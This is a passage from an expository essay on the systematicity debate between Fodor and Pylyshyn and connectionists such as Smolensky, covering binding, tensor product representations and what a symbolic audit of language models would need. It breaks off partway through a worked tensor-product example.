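# The Systematicity Debate and Whether Neural Networks Can Be Audited Symbolically

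## Systematicity, symbols and what a symbolic audit would be

People who understand "Ann loves Bill" also understand "Bill loves Ann". This is an example of systematicity, which means that the ability to represent or understand one thing comes with the ability to represent structurally related things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn named the property in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that because human thought is systematic, a neural network could account for it only by implementing a system of symbols. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disputed that conclusion ever since.

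The dispute was about minds, but it now also bears on how to audit language models. These models are neural networks, which work by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. An auditor would rather read symbols and rules, and whether a model contains any depends on much the same issues that divided Fodor and Pylyshyn from their critics.

### Systematicity, compositionality and productivity

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by comparing two ways of learning a language. A traveller with a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each phrase can be memorised without the others. Nobody knows their native language like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind made of such disconnected abilities "punctate". They doubted that punctate minds are common even among animals without language, though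 they acknowledged that this was a bet. If such minds were common, we would often find animals that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but can never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

Systematicity has limits. It does not hold for vocabulary, since knowing the word "cat" does not help someone understand "deciduous conifer". Recombining familiar phrases does not always produce something intelligible either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the example of a speaker who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" but may not understand "within a watch". It is probably safest to treat systematicity as a strong regularity among expressions of the same grammatical form, and to leave open how far it extends.

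Compositionality differs from systematicity, although the two usually occur together. Compositionality is the property that the meaning of a whole is fixed by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, whereas systematicity is a pattern in what someone can do. A code in which "Ann" may only come first and "Bill" may only come last could be compositional and still have no way to express that Bill loves Ann. In the debate, compositionality is normally used to explain systematicity. A speaker who knows the three words, and knows how English marks who does the loving, already has everything needed for both "Ann loves Bill" and "Bill loves Ann". This explanation works only if the words mean roughly the same thing in both sentences, so it fails for idioms. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" usually mean doesn't help much in understanding the idiom "the man kicked the bucket".

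Productivity is the capacity for unboundedly many thoughts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, someone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on without end. A code with three names and one verb yields only nine sentences of the form "Ann loves Bill", so a system that handles all nine is systematic but not productive. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that thought is productive too, but everyone has only finitely many thoughts, so the claim rests on an idealization that their opponents did not accept. They therefore relied on systematicity, which shows up in short, ordinary sentences.

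### Trees, vectors and the binding problem

A linguist would draw "Ann loves Bill" as a tree. One branch holds the subject, "Ann", and the other holds the verb phrase, which splits into "loves" and "Bill". Each of these parts is a constituent, a part of the representation that has its own meaning. The same symbol for Ann appears in the tree for "Bill loves Ann", but in a different place. A neural network instead represents a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows a tree and a vector for one sentence side by side. The vector has about fifty entries, starting with 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763, and no part of it looks like a subject.

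How could a list of numbers hold a sentence? The simplest idea is to give every word its own vector and add them up. Take vectors with two entries, with values chosen only for illustration:

- cats = [1.0, 0.5]
- chase = [0.2, 1.5]
- dogs = [2.0, −0.3]

The code for "cats chase dogs" is then [1.0 + 0.2 + 2.0, 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.3], which is [3.2, 1.7]. The code for "dogs chase cats" adds the same three vectors in another order, so it is also [3.2, 1.7]. Longer vectors would not help, because a sum never depends on the order of its terms. A later part of the network that receives only [3.2, 1.7] has no information about who is chasing whom. Summing also gives the same code to 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and to "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

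The binding problem is how a network can tie each piece of information to the thing or position it belongs to. The name comes from neuroscience. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) illustrate the problem with fruit in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. If a network represents a scene by switching on "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", a red apple beside a green pear produces the same activity as a green apple beside a red pear.

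One repair is to use one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, so that the two chasing sentences get different codes. But 10,000 words in 20 positions would then need 200,000 vectors, whereas a code that treated words and positions separately could manage with 10,020. The repair also gives up systematicity, since a network could have the vector for cats-as-subject and lack the one for cats-as-object. And it fails when a sentence has two clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, coded as a set of features such as "John-agent", "loves" and "Mary-patient". The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same features, because "Mary-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

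A better code would build cats-as-subject from a vector for cats and a vector for the subject position. Here cats is called the filler and subject is called the role. Combining them is called binding, and recovering the filler from the result is called unbinding. The best-known method uses tensor products and comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.

### What goes on inside a language model

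A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the standard design, the transformer. The model first turns each token into a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time, so that each token's vector comes to reflect its context. These intermediate vectors are the model's activation vectors. They change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and then kept fixed.

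Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a weighted combination of information from other tokens, with larger weights on the more relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". A transformer represents a sentence as a row of vectors, one for each token, but this does not by itself solve the binding problem. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so that vector must contain whatever information from the sentence the prediction needs, and attention moves the information there by adding vectors together.

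Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks carry out their computations, assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation vector is a sum of vectors that each stand for a concept. The toy code for cats and dogs was an example. McCoy and colleagues point out that the hypothesis in this simple form has the same problem with word order as the toy code.

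A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a word is singular or plural, from the activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, in the hope that each dictionary entry will correspond to a recognisable concept. In one well-known case, an entry corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its weight made the model keep mentioning the bridge.

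A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's vectors, but as Millière and Buckner stress, the model may not use it. A causal intervention tests whether it does by changing an internal representation and checking whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. In one experiment they cite, researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that the model had been relying on that information.

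### What a symbolic audit would have to deliver

A symbolic audit checks a network by translating its internal computation into symbols and rules that a person or a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a formal proof) can verify. Nobody in the 1988 debate proposed one, so the requirements given here are inferred. To be worth doing, an audit would need a description of the network that is readable, faithful, complete enough and practical to check.

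Subject-verb agreement illustrates the demands. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should prefer "are" to "is". An auditor might propose that the model follows a rule: find the main noun of the subject, and give the verb the same number.

Anyone can read that rule. The model's weights and wiring also describe exactly what it computes, but no person could follow a calculation through billions of weights. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, wrote that symbolic knowledge is valuable in science and law because many people have access to it and different people can reliably check whether a conclusion follows. Auditors want access and reliable checking too.

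The rule might also be wrong about the mechanism. A model that simply copied the number of the nearest noun would also get "The keys to the cabinets are" right, and would make mistakes only when the nearest noun and the main noun differ in number. The description therefore has to be faithful, meaning that the process it describes actually produces the behaviour, and good test results do not establish this. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, recall animals that passed a test meant to show that they understood "same" and "different", though some were responding only to how much variety the display contained. They criticise machine-learning researchers for continuing to test for systematic behaviour when Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about systematic representations.

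Fodor and Pylyshyn counted a system as a symbol processor only if the structure of its symbols causes what it does. They warned that the labels in a network diagram cause nothing, because relabeling every node leaves the machine running exactly as before. They were writing about the diagrams of the 1980s, but the warning also applies to any label that an auditor attaches to a vector today.

To be complete, a description has to cover the behaviour the audit is meant to check. A faithful account of verb agreement is no use to a bank that wants to know whether a model will ever send money to an account the customer did not name. The residual is whatever the description leaves unexplained in the network's activity or behaviour. A small residual can be harmless, but it can also include the case the bank was worried about.

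An audit must also be practical to carry out. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences of English as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. That is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷, and a machine that tried a million sentences a second would need some 14,000 years to check them all. Checking a rule against every input is therefore infeasible even for short texts. A description could make an audit feasible if it let someone reason about all inputs of a given form at once, much as one can verify a rule of algebra without trying every number. The demands on an audit also conflict, because adding exceptions to make a rule more complete makes it harder to read and check.

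### Three positions and what each predicts

Three positions on how networks relate to symbols remain from the debate. Their defenders made no predictions about audits, so the predictions here are again inferences, made by applying theories of mind to language models.

Implementationalism is the view that a network can be systematic only by implementing a symbol system, roughly as a chip implements a program. If it is true, a systematic language model has an exact translation into symbols and rules, though the translation may be hard to find. Russin and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, object that people invoke the possibility that networks implement symbol systems to fend off the challenge from neural networks, without deriving any tangible prediction from it. The existence of an exact translation would be a tangible prediction, and researchers can look for one.

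Limitivism, which goes back to Smolensky, is the view that networks approximate symbol systems and match them exactly only in a limit. On Smolensky's account, hard rules can describe a network's competence, but its behaviour comes from satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once, so it will typically deviate from the rules. If this is right, an auditor should expect a symbolic translation of a network to leave a residual, and should find out how large the residual is and where it occurs.

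Eliminativism is the view that symbolic accounts of how a network works are at best rough summaries and can be dropped from the theory. (Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word for the more drastic view that psychology can do without representations altogether.) If eliminativists are right, an auditor may still be able to write rules that fit the model's behaviour on the cases examined, but has no good reason to trust those rules on new cases.

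## The classical view that systematic thought requires symbols

Implementationalism began as the conclusion of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about the human mind. Their opponents, the connectionists, modelled the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections. Both sides believed in mental representations but disagreed about whether those representations have constituents and whether mental processes respond to how the constituents are arranged.

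### What makes a system classical

Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical system as one whose complex representations are compositional and contain simpler ones as constituents, and whose processes depend on the form of those representations. For example, a rule can turn any expression of the form "P and Q" into P, however long P and Q are, because the rule only requires an "and" with an expression on either side.

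Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The network has a node labeled "A and B", and activity in that node switches on another node labeled "A". On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", whereas in the network only the node's label has parts. The classical machine can use the same rule to infer C from "C and D", but the network needs new nodes and a new link.

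Connectionists often pointed out that their networks used distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units represents what a single node otherwise would. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this made no difference to their argument. A pattern over a thousand units has parts, but those parts are constituents only if they have meanings of their own, and they need not. Much of the later debate was about whether Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed distributed representations too quickly.

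### From systematic thought to symbols

The 1988 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human abilities to think and reason come in structurally related groups.
2. A classical system explains this, because related thoughts share constituents and the system's processes respond to form.
3. A network whose representations have no constituents, and whose only relations are causal links, could have any collection of abilities, related or not.
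4. So the mind is not a network of that kind at the level of its thoughts, though it may be one at a lower level.

The argument that abilities come in related groups starts with language. Suppose English allows any sentence made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases. Then someone who knows this rule and the words can understand "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were an indivisible unit, a person who understood one would be no more likely to understand another than someone who understands "rabbit" is to understand "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument to thought by assuming that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. Anyone who understands both sentences about John and the girl can therefore think both thoughts,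 and the natural explanation is again that the two thoughts have the same parts.

The argument from productivity also concerns memory. A Turing machine, the idealised computer behind classical theories, has a fixed program and a tape that serves as its memory, so a longer tape lets it handle longer problems without changing the program. People seem similar, since pencil and paper help them with long sentences without teaching them any grammar. A network's only memory is its units and connections, so enlarging the memory produces a different network. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, doubted that people have this open-ended capacity, because hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that clauses within clauses are not in themselves the problem, since people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that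 ate the rat" and can go on adding clauses.

Inferential coherence is systematicity in reasoning. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a sentence that lists four people, can also infer it from one that lists three. A classical system uses one rule for all these cases. The toy network needs a separate node for every premise, so its design allows a mind that can make the inference from one, three or five names but not from two, four or six. It also allows a mind whose ability to simplify a premise depends on something irrelevant to the inference, such as the day it acquired the premise.

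Reasoning also requires words to keep their meanings. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. Smolensky had proposed that a representation's meaning is merely similar from one context to the next, and Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nobody had said what kind of similarity would keep the inference valid. It isn't enough for both relations to be transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about the relative speed of turtles and Ferraris.

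Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists treat a mind's representations as a list, and any collection of items can make up a list. A connectionist could respond by stipulating that every network with a representation of aRb (a stands in relation R to b, as in "Ann loves Bill") also has one of bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this stipulation explains nothing unless some mechanism enforces it, and that classical architecture was the only known mechanism that did so.

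### The implementation dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be systematic, since an engineer can build a Turing machine out of network units and give it a language with constituents. But they argued that the symbol system then explains the systematicity, and a theory of the units explains only how the symbol system runs. They compared this to geology, where scientists who model the molecules in rocks do not claim to have a new theory that does without rocks and rivers.

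In *Systematicity redux*, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, who had defended the argument alongside Fodor, stated the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If they cannot explain systematicity, they lack an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with constituents, they have no alternative to the classical theory.

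One possible reply is to accept structured representations but keep association as the process that leads from one thought to the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that David Hume had already tried this. They objected that associations grow stronger when two ideas often occur together, whatever the structure of either idea, so the process makes no use of that structure. Another reply is to give up on a general theory of the mind and use networks only for the parts of thinking that consist of statistical inference, which Fodor and Pylyshyn expected to be small. The success of language models, which learn by fitting the statistics of text, makes that expectation look doubtful for machines, though the argument was about minds.

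### A language of four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that trained networks have not answered the challenge. They base this partly on experiments in which one such network behaved unsystematically. They also give a thought experiment in which the behaviour is perfect but the challenge remains.

In a hypothetical population of minds, everyone's language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A four-row lookup table handles this language without error, and Goodale and Mascarenhas think this is probably the most efficient way to build such a mind. But the table does not explain why every mind has all four sentences. A table can hold any of the sixteen possible lists of these sentences equally well, counting the empty one, so if tables are all we have to go on, it is a coincidence that every mind has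 the complete list. The grammar "a name, then R, then a name", with a and b as the names, produces exactly these four sentences, so describing the minds by this grammar explains why none of them has only three.

The example shows that the original challenge was to explain systematic behaviour, and that producing it is not enough. It also separates two requirements that Fodor and Pylyshyn combined in 1988. Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that each mind might really run on a table, and require only that some level of analysis capture the pattern across minds. Fodor and Pylyshyn also required the structure of the symbols to cause the behaviour, and in a table of four unanalysed rows it does not. The difference matters to an auditor, who needs to know what is going on inside one particular model.

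### Symbol systems can be unsystematic too

Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical theories do not explain systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his counterexample, a Turing machine with six words: John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of these sentences with the names swapped. The machine is compositional, because it builds sentences from reusable parts whose meanings stay fixed, yet it can represent John loving Mary without being able to represent Mary loving John.

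Recursive rules, which can apply to their own output, do not solve the problem. A system with a recursive rule for "not" can represent the denial of any sentence it can represent, the denial of that denial, and so on. This is a kind of systematic relation, but the system may still be able to represent "John loves Mary" without being able to represent "Mary loves John".

Classicists answer that symbol systems are systematic by default, whereas networks need special design to be systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", which they write as I(a, b, c). The simplest grammar allows any name in any position, so three names yield 27 sentences, including every rearrangement of Ann, Bill and Claire. Making the system unsystematic requires extra rules, for example that only a may come first and only b and c may come later, which leaves four sentences.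 The restricted grammar is more complicated, and a theorist who proposed it would have to justify the restriction.

Aizawa wanted more than a default. He thought systematicity should follow from a theory's basic commitments without an added arbitrary assumption, and he drew this standard from astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could account for this only by adding an assumption that kept the two planets' orbits in line with the Sun. In Copernicus's theory it followed from the basic layout, because both planets circle the Sun. By this standard, a connectionist who adds a property that guarantees systematicity is in Ptolemy's position, since networks in general may have the property or lack it. So is a classicist who adds the unrestricted grammar. The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley agreed that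 the two sides were in the same position, but concluded that both had an explanation, because each theory entails systematicity given the right assumption. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replied that the assumptions are arbitrary on both sides and that this undermines both explanations.

The "by default" answer gives classicists an advantage in simplicity, but how large an advantage depends on the size of the language. For a language of four sentences, the table is the simplest thing to build.

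Steven Phillips and William Wilson were also dissatisfied with the answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that in 2014 Phillips and Wilson used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them, to identify exactly which symbolic theories have to be systematic. A standard construction called the product shows how mathematics can exclude gaps. The product of the set {a, b} with itself must contain every ordered pair of members: (a, a), (a, b), (b, a) and (b, b). If minds formed thoughts in this way, the four-sentence language could not have a sentence missing. A critic could still ask why minds should use products rather than some construction with gaps, which is Aizawa's objection again.

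### Whether the best explanation is good enough

Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, objected more generally that the step from "classical theories best explain systematicity" to "the mind is classical" is an invalid inference to the best explanation. There is certainly reason to worry, because the best explanation found after a short search may not be the true one. Fodor and Pylyshyn supported their explanation partly by remarking that "there don't seem to be any others on offer", and in 1988 connectionists had only just begun to look for one.

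Inference to the best explanation is nonetheless ordinary scientific practice. Aizawa defends this form of argument in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, where he takes the better explanation to be the simpler one with fewer ad hoc assumptions. Astronomers had good reason to prefer Copernicus's theory on these grounds. Aizawa's defence supports the form of the argument but doesn't settle which side wins, because he thinks the classical explanation also contains an ad hoc assumption. Antony seems about right that connectionists faced an important empirical challenge and that classicists had not proved their own theory.

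### Chalmers's "simplest refutation"

In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers set out what he called the simplest refutation of their argument, which is that it would prove too much if it worked. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with one node per concept cannot have compositional meanings, and that spreading the concepts over many units makes no difference. Those two cases cover every network, so if the reasoning is correct, no network has compositional meanings, including one that implements a Turing machine. Everyone in the debate agrees that such a network can have them, so the reasoning must contain a mistake.

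Fodor and Pylyshyn made an exception for networks that implement symbol systems, but Chalmers found nothing in their argument that justified it. He compared them to a scientist who proves that life could not have arisen on any planet and, when someone mentions Earth, announces that she has proved that life arose only on Earth. If she repairs the proof to allow for Earth, it may well allow for other planets too.

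The argument can be read as exempting networks that implement classical systems from the start. On this reading, a system needs classical constituents to have compositional meanings, and only classical systems have such constituents, so a network that implements a classical system meets the requirement automatically. Chalmers considered and rejected this reading in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). It has some support in the original paper, where Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a network can have combinatorial representations if it implements a Turing machine, and deny only that it can have them while also being connectionist "at the cognitive level". In *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991), the philosopher Eric Lormand also held that the argument could survive Chalmers's criticism, although he thought it failed for another reason.

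Chalmers replied that on this reading the argument assumes what is in dispute, that compositional meanings require classical constituents. In a network with one node per concept, the node for Ann is fixed, and the network has the binding problem. In a Turing machine built from units, the symbol for Ann can appear on different squares of the tape at different times, so it isn't tied to a fixed set of units. Chalmers suggested that this mobility makes compositional meanings possible, and that distributed representations can have it without implementing a Turing machine. He pointed to Smolensky's tensor products and to a small network of his own that turned active sentences into passive ones without first extracting the words. If networks like these are systematic but not classical, the implementation dilemma leaves out a possibility.

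Fodor and McLaughlin answered that exhibiting a systematic network was not enough, because one could just as easily wire up an unsystematic one. Chalmers replied that a human brain with somewhat different wiring might not support systematic thought either. The relevant question is whether normal development reliably produces systematic brains, and he admitted that connectionists had no account of development that would settle it. For an artificial network the corresponding process is training, which researchers can repeat under different conditions.

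### How systematic people are

In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues doubt that human thought is as systematic as the argument requires. Their evidence includes the Wason selection task, in which people decide what to check to find out whether a rule has been broken. Most people easily work out whose age to check in a bar when the rule is that drinkers must be over 21. They do much worse when the rule has the same logical form but abstract content. A process that responded only to form would do equally well on both. People also use what they know about time and fruit to read "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" differently.

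Classicists usually reply by distinguishing competence from performance. People have a systematic ability, they say, but other things sometimes interfere with its use. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of someone who reacts oddly to a sentence about Bill because of an unpleasant experience with a person of that name. O'Reilly and colleagues object that engineers design symbolic AI systems to have as few performance limits as possible, yet those systems have had great difficulty with the common sense that people use effortlessly. This suggests that sensitivity to context is part of human intelligence and not just interference.

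O'Reilly and colleagues accept that people can learn logic and algebra, and can see the flaw in arguing that a feather is light, that what is light cannot be dark, and that a feather therefore cannot be dark. They describe a range from a lookup table, which handles exceptions but nothing new, to a purely combinatorial system, which handles new combinations but not exceptions. They think that different parts of the brain lie at different points between the two.

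The Wason results are a serious problem for the claim that human inference is systematic. They are less of a problem for the claim that human representation is systematic, since people who fail the abstract task can presumably still understand both the rule and the same rule with its terms swapped. Nobody in this exchange has identified a person who can think that John loves the girl but cannot think that the girl loves John.

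### Why an exact translation may be hard to find

If a language model is systematic because it implements a symbol system, auditors can infer that it has an exact translation into symbols and rules. They can also infer difficulties in finding that translation, mostly from what classicists themselves said about implementation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn described in a footnote what it takes for a physical system to contain symbol structures. There has to be a mapping, F, that assigns a physical state to each simple symbol. There also has to be a physical relation, which may be called B, that encodes a way of combining symbols, so that

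F(P and Q) = B(F(P), F(Q))

whatever P and Q are. For "(A and B) and C", the relation B joins the states for A and B, and then joins the result to the state for C. An auditor who knew F and B could decode every expression of this kind, however long. The argument from systematicity implies that there is such a mapping in any classical mind, but it contains no method for finding it.

The classical view also offers little help with where to look for symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn often used the VAX, a computer of the time, as an example. Symbols that are next to each other in an expression may be far apart in its memory, and a simple symbol need not take up less space than a complex one that contains it. Its circuits form a network in which activity spreads and elements change state at thresholds, much like a connectionist model. Someone who examined only the circuits might never guess that the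 machine was running a program one step at a time. If the location of symbols also changes with context, as Chalmers suggested, an auditor who searches for the units that stand for Ann may find none even though the model has a symbol for her.

The rules may be harder to find than the symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that a classical machine must store its data explicitly, but that its program can be built into the wiring. An auditor could therefore decode every symbol in a model, find no stored rules, and have to infer them from what the model does to the symbols. A model may also have several correct symbolic descriptions, because one computer can simulate another. A bank that wants to know where a model will send money needs a description in terms of accounts and customers, so a correct description of a lower-level machine that shuffles meaningless tokens would not help.

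Testing behaviour is not a substitute, because a table and a grammar give the same answers for the language of four sentences. An auditor could learn more by adding a third name, c, and teaching the system only aRc. If the system uses the grammar and now treats c as a name, it should also handle bRc, cRa, cRb and cRc without further teaching, whereas a table would gain only one row. Handling these sentences would be good evidence for something like a grammar, but the auditor would still not know F or B.

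Even a correct set of rules might not be enough to predict what a language model does. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that networks implement symbol systems but denied that anyone can explain thought at the symbolic level alone. They give the example of a procedure that adds two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from one and adding it to the other. The procedure manipulates symbols correctly, but it needs a million rounds to add a million and a million, a sum most people can do in less than a second. They also noted that Fodor and Pylyshyn explained how a classical system could show gradual and variable behaviour by letting continuous quantities in the underlying machinery decide which rule applies. If a language model works this way, an auditor who has all the rules will also need to measure those quantities to know which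 rule the model will follow in a given case.

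## Smolensky's view that symbols approximately describe vectors

Smolensky thought connectionists could escape the implementation dilemma. In a 1987 reply, he argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had failed to appreciate distributed representations, and that a pattern of activity over many units does have constituents. But he denied that a network with such constituents merely implements a symbol system. Limitivism originates in his view that a network's exact laws concern numbers, while symbols and rules describe the network approximately.

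### Exact laws for units, approximate rules for concepts

In his 1988 paper, Smolensky described networks at two levels. At the lower level, the state of a network is a list of activity values, one for each unit, and an equation determines how these values change as the units affect each other. The higher level consists of the concepts, such as coffee or voltage, that people use when they think about a task. A concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky's central hypothesis was that a complete, formal and precise description of skilled, intuitive thinking is generally feasible only at the lower level. A description in terms of concepts can still be useful, but it will leave something out, be informal, or hold only under some idealization.

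His reason was that patterns interact in more complicated ways than units do. One unit's influence on another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. To find out how the pattern for coffee influences another pattern, an analyst has to combine the effects of all the units involved, and can usually do this only approximately. Linear networks, in which each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, are an exception, because their patterns obey laws of exactly the same form as their units do. But linear networks have little computational power, so the exception does not help with interesting cases.

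Smolensky compared symbolic and connectionist models to classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a thrown ball almost perfectly but fails for an electron in an atom, and quantum mechanics explains both the success and the failure. Smolensky thought that connectionist theory should likewise explain when and why a symbolic description of the mind is accurate. He contrasted this with an ordinary computer, where a program and the machine code compiled from it both describe the same run exactly. He wrote that it would be a defeat for his research programme if networks turned out to be related to symbolic programs in that way.

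Classical mechanics is strictly speaking false, but Smolensky thought it would be naive to conclude from the comparison that symbolic theories of the mind are also false and should be discarded. In his view, successful lower-level theories usually enrich higher-level ones rather than replace them. Physicists keep classical mechanics because they know how small its errors are and where they occur. In 1988, nobody knew this about symbolic descriptions of networks.

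### A network that obeys Ohm's law when it can

Smolensky's best illustration is a small network he developed with Mary Riley. It answers questions about one simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a particular resistance increases. Some of its units represent whether the current, the voltages and the resistances have gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each remaining unit represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. The network's knowledge of Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, is spread across many of these combination units, and no single unit contains the law.

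When the network receives a question, its units change their values hundreds of times, fairly randomly at first and then less and less so. Smolensky defined a quantity called harmony, which measures how well a state of the network fits both the question and the constraints in its connections. The network searches for the state with the highest harmony. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it provably reaches the correct answer, so it behaves as though someone had written the laws of circuits into it. It also settles the parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a symbolic program that applies rules one after another.

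Under other conditions the resemblance breaks down. With less time, the network is more likely to settle on a wrong answer. If the question leaves out necessary information, the network picks one of several states that satisfy all the laws. If the question contradicts itself, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many laws as possible. Smolensky says the system can violate Ohm's law, but only if it has to. Limitivism is named after the ideal limit of well-posed questions and unlimited time, in which the hard rules describe the network's answers exactly.

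The example shows that a system without explicit rules can approximate rules closely, and that its exceptions can follow a pattern. It is weaker evidence about networks that learn. The circuit network's behaviour approximates the laws of physics because its designers built those laws into its connections. In a trained network, patterns of activity would be very unlikely to behave like symbols unless something about the task or the training favoured that outcome. Smolensky regarded the analysis of learned representations as an unsolved problem on which the success of his approach depended.

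Connections are also difficult to describe symbolically because they act as soft constraints. A hard rule has consequences on its own, whereas a connection only makes some states more likely, and other connections can outweigh it. Adding constraints can therefore reverse a conclusion that the network used to reach. Smolensky's example is Rumelhart and McClelland's model of how children learn the past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly and later start saying "goed". The model's connections are adequate for producing "went" while its vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. Training on regular verbs then builds strong connections that favour "-ed", and the network needs much more practice before it reliably produces "went" again. A rule about "go" that was true of the network early on could become false because of training on other verbs.

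Smolensky expected symbolic descriptions to be more accurate for deliberate rule-following. A novice who has memorised a rule in words recalls it, keeps it in mind and carries it out step by step. He thought rules could describe this process fairly precisely, even if a network does the recalling. With practice, new connections come to produce the answer directly, and the rules then describe the process less accurately.

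### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Smolensky's example of a constituent came from a debate in 1984, when Pylyshyn suggested how a connectionist might find the representation of coffee. One takes the representation of a cup with coffee and subtracts the representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky worked through this with some deliberately crude features. Suppose a cup with coffee activates units for:

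- an upright container with a handle
- a hot liquid
- a burnt odour
- a brown liquid with a flat top surface
- a brown liquid touching porcelain

An empty cup activates only the unit for the container, so the subtraction leaves the other four. These represent coffee only as it occurs in a cup. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee would give a different result, since ground coffee has no liquid surface and doesn't touch porcelain. Smolensky also considered a tree with coffee and a man with coffee, which would give other patterns.

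The phrase "cup with coffee" divides cleanly into words, but the network's pattern for it does not divide cleanly into coffee and cup, because the unit for brown liquid touching porcelain belongs only to their combination. The pattern for coffee also varies with context, while the word "coffee" is the same in every phrase. Smolensky summed up the difference by saying that a symbol's context in a symbol system consists of the other symbols around it, while in a network the context is inside the symbol and changes its makeup.

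Smolensky thought that the patterns for coffee share a family resemblance, and that this resemblance can mostly serve the same purpose as exact sameness in a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked this view with their example of "slower than". If Smolensky is right, we would expect inferences like the one in their example to usually work and sometimes fail. The coffee example also doesn't show how to represent who loves whom, because a list of active features has the binding problem: it doesn't specify who has which role.

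### Binding Ann to the subject role

Smolensky's solution to the binding problem was the tensor product representation. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives the full theory, which he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the structure into fillers and roles. In "Ann loves Bill", Ann fills the subject role and Bill fills the object role. (The verb can wait.)
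2. Choose a vector for each filler and each role.
3. Bind each filler to its role by multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The result is a table of numbers called the outer product, written with the sign ⊗.
4. Add the tables together, entry by entry.

Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bill be (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object be (0.6, 0.8). Then:

| | First row | Second row |
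|---|---|---|
| Ann ⊗ subject | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
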